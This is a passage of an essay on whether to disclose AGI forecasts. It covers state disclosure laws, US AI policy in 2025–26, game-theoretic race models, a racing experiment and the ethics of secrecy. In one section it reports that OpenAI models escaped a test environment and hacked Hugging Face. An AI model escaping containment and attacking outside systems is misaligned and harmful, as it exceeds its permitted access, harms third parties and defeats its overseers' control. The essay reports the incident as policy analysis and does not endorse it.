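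### What companies have to disclose

State legislatures did more than Congress to make companies share information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they can't punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

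New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

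Under these laws, the public learns very little about unreleased capabilities. California requires model reports only when a model is released. For models that a company uses internally, California and New York receive only the confidential risk summaries that Kwon and Casper described.

Suppose a company finds that its newest internal model can do a month of an engineer's work unaided. If nothing goes wrong and the company doesn't release the model, it needn't tell the public. The state might learn about it from the next confidential summary, but that summary covers catastrophic risks, and the company could reasonably decide that engineering ability isn't one. So the company could legally leave unreported the development that would most change a legislator's view of timelines.

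California has since added two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by the start of 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by the start of 2029. Both deadlines would come too late to help much if AGI arrived in 2027, and SB 813 again concentrates on models that companies have already released.

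People who warned about AGI can claim some credit for what these laws contain, but it's hard to say how much. In 2024, Toner, Saunders, Ball and Kokotajlo each asked for outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection or published safety practices, and much of that is now law. The request Ball and Kokotajlo put first, that companies announce major new capabilities when they first observe them, is largely missing. None of the laws depends on AGI being close, and a legislator worried only about criminals using current models had good reasons to vote for all of them.

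Whatever prompted them, the laws made states somewhat better prepared. A state official who hears about a dangerous incident within three days can respond. Before these laws, a company could have kept the incident to itself.

### Racing China

The response most alarming to anyone who had kept quiet to avoid a race came in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, made a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear whether matching humans would be enough.

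The report is 793 pages long but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with this recommendation. It doesn't say when AGI might arrive or present evidence that China is trying to build it. But Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI companies.

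The Commission justified its proposal by rivalry, but the commissioners must also have thought that AGI was attainable fairly soon, and somebody must have given them that idea. People don't recommend a crash programme to build something they expect in fifty years, and the original Manhattan Project took about three. A government body had learned that AGI might be close and enormously powerful, and its first response was to try to build it before anyone else, as people in the 2010s had feared.

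The defence act that became law thirteen months later created a planning committee rather than the crash programme the Commission had asked for. The recommendation may still have done some harm, since Chinese officials can read it and might reasonably see it as a sign of American intentions.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with experts' comments, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. To win that race, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends cutting regulation, exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them and expanding the electricity supply, where it says China has pulled ahead. It also recommends that spy agencies gather more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

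The plan never mentions AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission, arguing that the term has no clear definition and distracts from decisions about how to use AI well. AEI, another Washington think tank, published the opposite view, that silence about AGI and superintelligence could leave the country vulnerable to machines that outthink their creators and act against their wishes. Simple ignorance can't explain the omission, because Dean Ball, Kokotajlo's co-author, had joined the White House science office by then. But the plan doesn't read like the work of people preparing for AGI. According to the plan, the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by organisations, not a lack of better models.

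The plan does recommend several things that someone preparing for AGI would want. It notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It calls for better ways to test models, and for emergency procedures in case AI systems fail. A research hub in the Department of Labor would plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. The stated reasons are practical, such as that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems they don't understand. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations, but cautioned that work on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was unfinished.

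In November 2025, the White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its aims differ from those of the programme the Commission had proposed. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department must choose at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. The order refers to a race for technological dominance but does not mention AGI or China.

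Of these three documents, only the Commission's report proposes a race to AGI. The President's two programmes give competition and science as their reasons. This mildly supports the preparedness argument, because it suggests that the US government would have promoted AI hard even if nobody had warned it about AGI. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials who privately expected AGI might have left the word out to avoid ridicule, or to avoid telling China how much they thought was at stake.

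### The hacking scares of 2026

The federal government did more to protect itself in 2026, after AI models became very good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order also directed agencies to develop tests of hacking ability, share information about vulnerabilities and strengthen the government's defences, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

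Officials could learn from such tests what is coming, but companies take part voluntarily, and a month's notice doesn't help with models that companies never intend to release. An earlier draft had called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House dropped that after companies complained of overregulation. Trump explained that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reports. The White House issued the order because it feared hackers and weakened it because of rivalry with China. AGI played no obvious part in either decision.

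The public also learned little about how the tests would work. In August, the White House shared details of its testing framework with a handful of technology companies. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen AI safety advocates, from both left and right, asked the White House to publish the details, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to get them. This preparation may help officials spot a dangerous model, but it lacks legitimacy because citizens can't judge whether the tests are any good.

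By then, there had been a much more vivid warning. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman with 16 questions about the attack and plans for a Senate investigation. Soon after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. People familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motivation.

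That is about the most direct evidence there is that an insider's warning influenced the US Congress. The sources are anonymous and may have preferred a dramatic explanation to a complicated one, but it is still better evidence than the order of events alone.

Saunders had also resigned from a leading company and described similar dangers to senators in 2024, with far less effect. Coxon had a much bigger audience, but the break-in had also made the warning much easier to believe. Suppose Congress has a 2% chance of passing a serious safety law in an ordinary year, 4% if a respected insider resigns in protest, 10% if an AI system attacks another company, and 30% if both happen. The insider's warning adds only two percentage points in an ordinary year, when it seems to have achieved nothing, but twenty after an attack. Neither the warning nor the attack would have done much alone, so it would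 be a mistake to credit just one of them.

On this view, earlier warnings may have helped in a way that is hard to see, by giving legislators who had been briefed on AI escaping human control a reason to think the July attack was the beginning of something worse. Legislators who had never heard of that risk might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could compare how briefed legislators and similar colleagues who hadn't been briefed responded to the attack.

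Politicians also had other reasons to act. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Representative Bill Foster said AI was consistently one of the top issues his constituents raised, if not the top one. Even OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety rules. Some of these pressures favour quite different policies from those that a fear of AGI would. Limiting data centres to keep electricity cheap might slow AI development without making anyone better prepared for AGI. ControlAI doesn't support such limits, because they don't address the risk of superintelligence.

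On 29 September, the White House responded to the year's safety failures with a one-page accord signed by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump described the accord as morally binding and praised the companies' self-policing. Dario Amodei signed it but called it only a start. Unless Congress or an agency turns the promises into rules, a company can break them without legal penalty, so the accord does much more to draw attention to the problem than to prepare for it.

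On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In 2025, the absence of AGI from official documents was at least a weak clue to what officials were thinking. Now a federal document that mentions super intelligence may be about ordinary AI, such as a benefits chatbot.

Before the midterm elections, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they regained the majority. Such a committee could get Congress better evidence by demanding the internal test results that state laws let companies keep private, though Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may not want to give up jurisdiction.

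## Does informing competitors make a race more dangerous?

A congressional committee that published AI companies' internal test results would inform voters, but it would also show each company how far ahead of or behind its rivals it was. A company that learned it was far behind might give up, while one that learned it was almost level might skip safety tests to get ahead. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when to expect each reaction. The models leave out a great deal, but they help show what the fear of informing competitors depends on.

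### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which either works or causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The more precautions the winner takes, the less likely a disaster is.

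In the model, each team has a capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

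Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which cancels out the leader's advantage. It then wins, and that is worth almost s − Δ. The follower will accept defeat only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

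The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

Suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and enmity is 0.5. Then Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader would like to be more careful, but if it chose 0.6, the follower could win with safety of just under 0.4. The follower would prefer that to losing, which would be worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3.

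Now suppose each team knows only its own capability (private information). A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. For two teams, these effects balance at s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. A leader with capability 0.9 therefore chooses safety of 0.6. It is more careful than before because it doesn't know that its rival is close behind.

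Finally, suppose the teams don't know their own capability. Both then choose s = μ/(2e), capped at 1. If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013. People knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard it would be to build AI or which approach would work.

The results change a lot if the follower is further behind. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a leader that can see its rival's position chooses complete safety, while a leader that can't see it still chooses a safety level of 0.6. The table gives the chance of disaster for both pairs of teams (with μ = 1) and the average over every possible pair. All the figures come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity set to 0.5.

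| What the two teams know | 0.9 against 0.7 | 0.9 against 0.3 | Average if μ = 1 | Average if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 40% | 56% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 60% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

In the paper's model, learning their own capability never makes the teams safer. Learning each other's capabilities makes them safer on average when μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, is 1, but more dangerous when μ is 2. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks when they are weak, so the winner takes big risks only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as μ rises. Teams that know each other's capabilities take big risks whenever the top two are close, which remains fairly common as μ rises. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's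 capabilities is therefore too simple.

### When luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the team with the lower score some chance of winning. Their competitors are states developing a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

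1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m is called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1, 73% when m = 5 and 88% when m = 10. In the limit as m grows, the higher score always wins and the formula s = Δ/e applies again.

In a less decisive race, a state gains less by cutting corners, so it usually takes more care. Decisiveness also affects whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but they cut back drastically on safety when they discover they are close. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. (At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.) An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that public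 information is more dangerous than private only in highly decisive races. The averages for μ = 1 in the table show that it isn't always more dangerous even in those races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, when the two superpowers were close in the race, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. In the race to build long-range missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a huge arsenal but kept its real size secret. The United States thought it was far behind and built missiles as fast as it could. It discovered its mistake in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure of the Soviet arsenal's real size might have prevented much of that build-up.

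These cases show that both reactions happen, but they are a weak test of the model because the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The missile case also fits the model awkwardly, because states in the model are uncertain about their rivals but not systematically wrong, while American officials overestimated Soviet missile numbers by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

The atomic bomb is more instructive because the race changed as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then spent enormous sums and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown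 that this was improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive as its end became easier to predict.

If AI development follows the same pattern, the people who kept quiet in the 2010s were cautious at the wrong time. Nobody knew then which methods would lead to AGI, so a small lead mattered little and knowing about rivals' progress should have done the least harm. That knowledge should do the most harm near the end of the race, when governments also most need to know what companies have built.

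Exaggeration can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may lead competitors to take risks that gain them little. Their example was media excitement in 2023 that human-level AI was about to arrive, which they contrasted with the views of experts who thought it was decades away. The example is less convincing now that many forecasters expect AGI very soon, but a competitor that wrongly believes every month matters will still neglect safety for no benefit.

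If the eventual loser of a race also runs dangerous tests along the way, both sides' precautions matter. Each side then suffers only part of the harm caused by its own carelessness, so both become less careful. AI companies already run powerful unreleased models internally, so this version of the race model probably fits them better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

### Safety warnings that hint at progress

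*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines how far a laboratory can reveal a danger without revealing its position in the race. In the paper's model, a laboratory finds proof that AI can do something dangerous and decides whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders, for example by prompting software companies to fix a security flaw. But advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so even a warning without technical details lets a rival infer that the laboratory has probably made progress.

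The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Speeding up is worth more if the laboratory is advanced, because there is more to catch up with, but proof of the danger also makes haste look riskier. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Here v_H is what the rival gains by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced, and v_L is what it gains if not. c is the ordinary cost of speeding up, and h is the extra expected cost from the proven danger. In Ding's example, v_H = 10, v_L = 0 and c = h = 3, so u = 0.6. Without any warning, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the laboratory is advanced and keeps to its planned pace. If laboratories published every danger they found, a warning would raise that to 70%, and the rival would speed up.

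But laboratories don't have to publish. In the example, publishing is worth 4 to a laboratory, and the cost of preparing the report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. If the rival always sped up, then among laboratories that had found a danger, only one in twelve of the advanced ones would publish, compared with one in four of the others. The chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would then be only 44%, too low for the rival to choose to speed up. If the rival never sped up, both kinds would publish equally often and that chance would return to 70%.

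Neither pattern can last, so the model's equilibrium lies between them. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and a laboratory that issues a warning has exactly a 60% chance of being advanced. About 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary warnings, because the laboratories furthest ahead have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

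In this model, every voluntary warning still lowers the expected risk of an accident, provided that nobody pays the laboratory to give it. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points because defenders act on it, but if the rival speeds up, the chance rises by four points. A laboratory must pay to prepare the report and may lose some of its lead by publishing. If its only gain is protection from an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when it expects the warning to reduce the risk overall.

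Rewards for reporting weaken that guarantee. Without a reward, the rival speeds up after about 11% of warnings. A modest reward prompts more warnings and lowers the accident risk further, but a large one also attracts warnings that do more harm than good. If publishing is worth 7 to the laboratory instead of 4, the rival always speeds up and accidents become more likely than if nobody could give warnings. Favourable publicity would have the same effect as a government payment, and AI companies can get plenty of it by announcing that their models are frighteningly capable.

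The result changes considerably when Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival can't see. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report reduces risk by two points instead of three. Less advanced laboratories continue to publish, while about a third of the advanced laboratories that report a danger now do so confidentially. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, instead of 61%. If it sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to confidential reports. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, which aren't worth chasing, so the rival would have no reason to speed up.

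The confidential channel reduces accident risk more than six times as much as public warnings do on their own. In Ding's example, it also raises the chance that a laboratory with a proven danger warns the public, from about 21% to 24%, because a public warning is then less likely to provoke the rival. Citizens would still miss a third of the advanced laboratories' reports, and the benefit depends on the confidential reports not leaking.

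### Two cases from 2026

Ding's main example of a warning that also advertised progress is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the Mythos model on 7 April. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to large software companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws. It withheld the details of many flaws that nobody had yet fixed. But the test results published with the warning showed rivals directly that Mythos was better at coding than any earlier model.

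A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted security researchers access to its models. The programme had been running since February, and although the timing looks like a reaction, Ding cautions that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Even if it did, giving defenders better tools sooner doesn't necessarily make an accident more likely. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was even partly right, Anthropic stood to benefit commercially from the warning, and Ding's guarantee that voluntary warnings reduce risk doesn't cover it. The warning may well have reduced risk anyway, since it led people to repair real flaws.

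A case unrelated to safety offers better evidence of a rival reacting to news. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. It promptly set AI agents to work on all the problems that were still open. The agents first solved a related problem about fluids, so OpenAI concentrated on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, some 88 hours after the effort began.

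OpenAI says that the rumours and a sudden improvement in its newest model both prompted the effort, so it might have tried the problems soon even without the rumours. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the two mathematicians whose work led to the rumours, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team working on Navier–Stokes. He alleges that the company changed its approach after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. The rumours probably affected when OpenAI acted and how much effort it made, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

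The case supports both sides of the argument over disclosure. The mathematicians had announced nothing, yet a rival heard about their progress within days, as the preparedness argument would predict. But OpenAI was also able to redirect a huge effort as soon as it heard. This is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view that rivals are already racing at full effort, although moving agents from one task to another doesn't increase the total amount of work. The rumour was also inaccurate, since according to OpenAI the pair had solved a different problem about fluids. Even a false report of success may therefore be enough to make a competitor redirect its effort.

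### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people recruited online completed a simplified AI race in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won a prize of about £2, and tied players shared it.

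A winner who had played Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

In the main analysis, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They added the 10% version later. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble didn't predict how they played.

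The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players' odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after their opponent had chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe, is much weaker. In a simple analysis, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe, and the estimate pointed slightly the other way. The effect appeared only in a more complicated analysis, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis didn't account for each player's first move.

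Players could always see their rival's position, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made them safer. A direct test would show the position to some pairs and hide it from others. An unsafe player also endangered only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. And people playing for a few pounds may behave quite differently from a company's board or a defence ministry. Still, players copied their rivals' carelessness. If companies do the same, news that a competitor is skipping safety tests could do more damage than news that it is ahead, and news that it is being careful could help.

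### Telling citizens is different from telling rivals

The models mostly concern what competitors know about each other, not when they expect AGI. A company that reads "AGI is likely within ten years" still can't tell whether its nearest rival is two months or two years behind. So the danger of revealing a narrow lead is a better argument against making companies' internal test results public, as Kokotajlo wants, than against publishing forecasts. The argument is weaker if rivals already know roughly how far apart they are.

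The competitors may well be close. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Test scores don't translate directly into the Δ of the models, but competitors that can already see such figures would learn less from further disclosure.

A forecast could still make a race more dangerous by attracting new competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when teams know everyone's capability, from 56% to 72% when they know only their own, and from zero to 60% when they know no one's, not even their own. New entrants were much of what people feared in the 2010s, and these figures support that fear better than the models' results about information do. But the models can't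 predict whether a forecast would attract new entrants, because they don't explain why a team enters a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they simply assume who takes part and how much each can spend.

A forecast could also increase enmity, which depends partly on existing rivalry but also on how powerful the technology is, because losing the race to a more powerful technology matters more. If officials become convinced that AGI would give its owner control of the world, enmity, e, might rise from 0.5 to 1. The leader with capability 0.9 would then cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%, even though neither team had learned anything about the other.

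None of the three models includes the date when AGI arrives, so they can't weigh alignment researchers' lost time against officials' extra lead time.

They also contain no government that could restrain every competitor, but we can add one to the earlier example, where the teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and enmity is 0.5. Suppose a government can force both teams to choose safety of at least 0.5. The leader can then choose 0.7 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. But if the government can restrain only the leader, the follower wins with safety of just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to about 70%. So telling a government that AGI may be near could halve the danger or increase it, depending on whether the government's rules reach every serious competitor.

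No government can impose such rules on both American and Chinese developers. Governments might also use the news to justify fewer rules, and Abiri describes officials and companies in several countries already arguing that safety regulation would make them lose the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, the worst warning would be one that convinced Washington it was in such a race, and Washington's response then convinced Beijing.

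Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a government to enforce it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so both sides have reason to comply. But countries would struggle to negotiate such a pact if they had no idea who was ahead, or to keep it if neither could tell whether the other was cheating. Some of the information that makes a close race more dangerous may therefore also be necessary for ending it.

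## Do citizens have a claim to be told, whatever the consequences?

In race models, whether disclosure is good depends on its results, such as whether rivals speed up or accidents become more likely. But perhaps people have a right to know about a decision that could transform or end their lives, much as a patient has a right to a diagnosis. A doctor should answer a patient who asks, even when the doctor is sure the news won't help the patient live longer. People also don't have a right to all useful information. A chemist who publishes a cheaper way to make a medicine does a lot of good, but nobody had a right to demand it.

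The preparation half of the preparedness argument depends entirely on the results of a warning, but the legitimacy half does not have to. Someone who believes in a right to know might give a warning even if it led to no useful preparation and brought AGI forward by a month. Pitseys's *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* defends a similar position about politics in general. Publicity can worsen political discussion by encouraging crowd-pleasing and conformity, but Pitseys thinks the ideal of public deliberation still justifies it.

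### Kant, Sidgwick and Bok

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity". Suppose a large state wants to swallow a small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced this principle, the small states would unite against it, and Kant took this as a sign of injustice. The test only requires imagining what would happen if a principle were made public, and passing it doesn't prove that the principle is right.

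The people who kept quiet about AGI in the 2010s seem to fail the test. If they had announced that they were hiding their forecasts to avoid starting a race, competitors would have guessed the forecasts. But police who plan a surprise raid on the mafia can't announce the date either, and the raid isn't unjust. The more general principle that police may keep the dates of raids secret passes easily. The principle that researchers may withhold forecasts likely to start a dangerous race probably passes too. The result depends on how generally one states the principle, so the test can't settle the matter.

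Kant's test is also easier for the powerful to pass. A ruler whom nobody can resist loses nothing by announcing that he will execute rebels. A company that openly says it will build superintelligence, and expects nobody to stop it, passes for much the same reason.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done in secret. For example, an occasional lie may do good, but if everyone learned that lying is sometimes fine, people would lie too much. Sidgwick added that this opinion about secrecy "should itself be kept comparatively secret". The hosts of the private talk in 2018 came close to following that advice when they demanded confidentiality about short timelines. Like Sidgwick, they feared that the public would draw the wrong lesson from a true belief. Outsiders couldn't object to the hosts' reasoning because they didn't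 know the hosts were withholding anything.

The philosopher Sissela Bok took a position between these two in her 1982 book *Secrets*. In passages that Lee quotes in *Bok*, she writes that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does, and she defines secrecy as intentionally keeping information from someone. Kirkus Reviews noted that Bok offers no single criterion for judging secrecy, though she tends to mistrust it in public life.

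On Bok's definition, a researcher who talks a colleague out of publishing a forecast is keeping a secret, but one who never mentions a forecast because nobody asks is not. A researcher who privately expects AGI in five years but tells a legislator that it is many decades away is lying, which is much harder to excuse than keeping a secret.

### Keeping a secret in public

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) developed a more practical standard for governments. He starts from the problem that citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they want only work in secret. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, a later discussion of the essay, gives his two conditions. Secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the decision to keep a policy secret must itself be public.

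Voters need to know that the police carry out surprise raids, even if they aren't told about tonight's, so that they can argue about the practice and vote out a mayor who abuses it. The United States has often fallen short of this standard. In the 2004 book version of *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson reports that the government was creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, and that until recently even its rules for classifying them had been secret.

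In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if the public knows that officials are withholding a particular piece of information, and deep if a small group conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. Most secrets fall somewhere between, and their depth depends on how many people know of them, what sort of people know, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

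A forecast of AGI is hard to keep as a shallow secret, because the reason for silence reveals the forecast. Anyone who says "I won't tell you when I expect AGI, because it might start a race" has told you that they expect it fairly soon. Similarly, American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because admitting it exists would reveal what is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that such a refusal can be compatible with publicity if people have openly debated the general rule behind it and somebody checks how officials apply it.

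Researchers could also have adopted a general rule. A group could have announced when it was founded that its members would never publish dates for AGI, near or distant, and explained why. Outsiders could then have criticised the rule, and rivals would have learned little from it, provided that groups with long timelines adopted it as well. Otherwise, adopting the rule would itself have suggested that a group expected AGI soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, did something similar for its research in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most new results private by default.

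Companies can more easily meet Thompson's second condition when they hide capabilities. They can publish what kinds of results they withhold, for how long, and which outsiders see them in the meantime. Anthropic kept a shallow secret when it redacted METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, because readers still knew what sort of evidence was missing and what reason the company gave. A powerful model that a company uses internally and never mentions is a much deeper secret, even though everybody knows that companies have unreleased models of some kind.

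Thompson's necessity condition is harder for companies to meet. Keeping a method from terrorists may meet it, but withholding a test result from customers to avoid embarrassment doesn't.

### What private researchers owe

Thompson was writing about officials, and most arguments for a right to know concern governments. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, for example, argues that citizens of a democracy have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why. Officials act in citizens' name, spend their taxes and can send them to prison, but an AI researcher at a private company does none of these things.

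A private company can impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, is wary of letting majorities control what other people build, but thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a company whose leaders believe their product has a real chance of killing everyone owes the public an account of that risk, even if it has never taken public money.

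An academic who only predicts what companies will build doesn't impose that risk, and so owes the public much less. Any duty the academic has to speak up resembles the duty to shout when a stranger steps in front of a bus, which doesn't apply if shouting would make things worse. So the strongest version of the claim to be told, which holds even when disclosure has some bad effects, applies to AI companies and governments but hardly to most of the people who kept quiet in the 2010s. Those who advised governments or large funders are a harder case, because other people relied on their advice.

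Employees know about the risk but usually don't control it, so the duty to disclose falls mainly on their employer. But an employer that fails in that duty has no good reason to stop its employees from warning people. The signatories of the 2024 open letter on the right to warn demanded roughly this freedom for employees.

### Public input and public control

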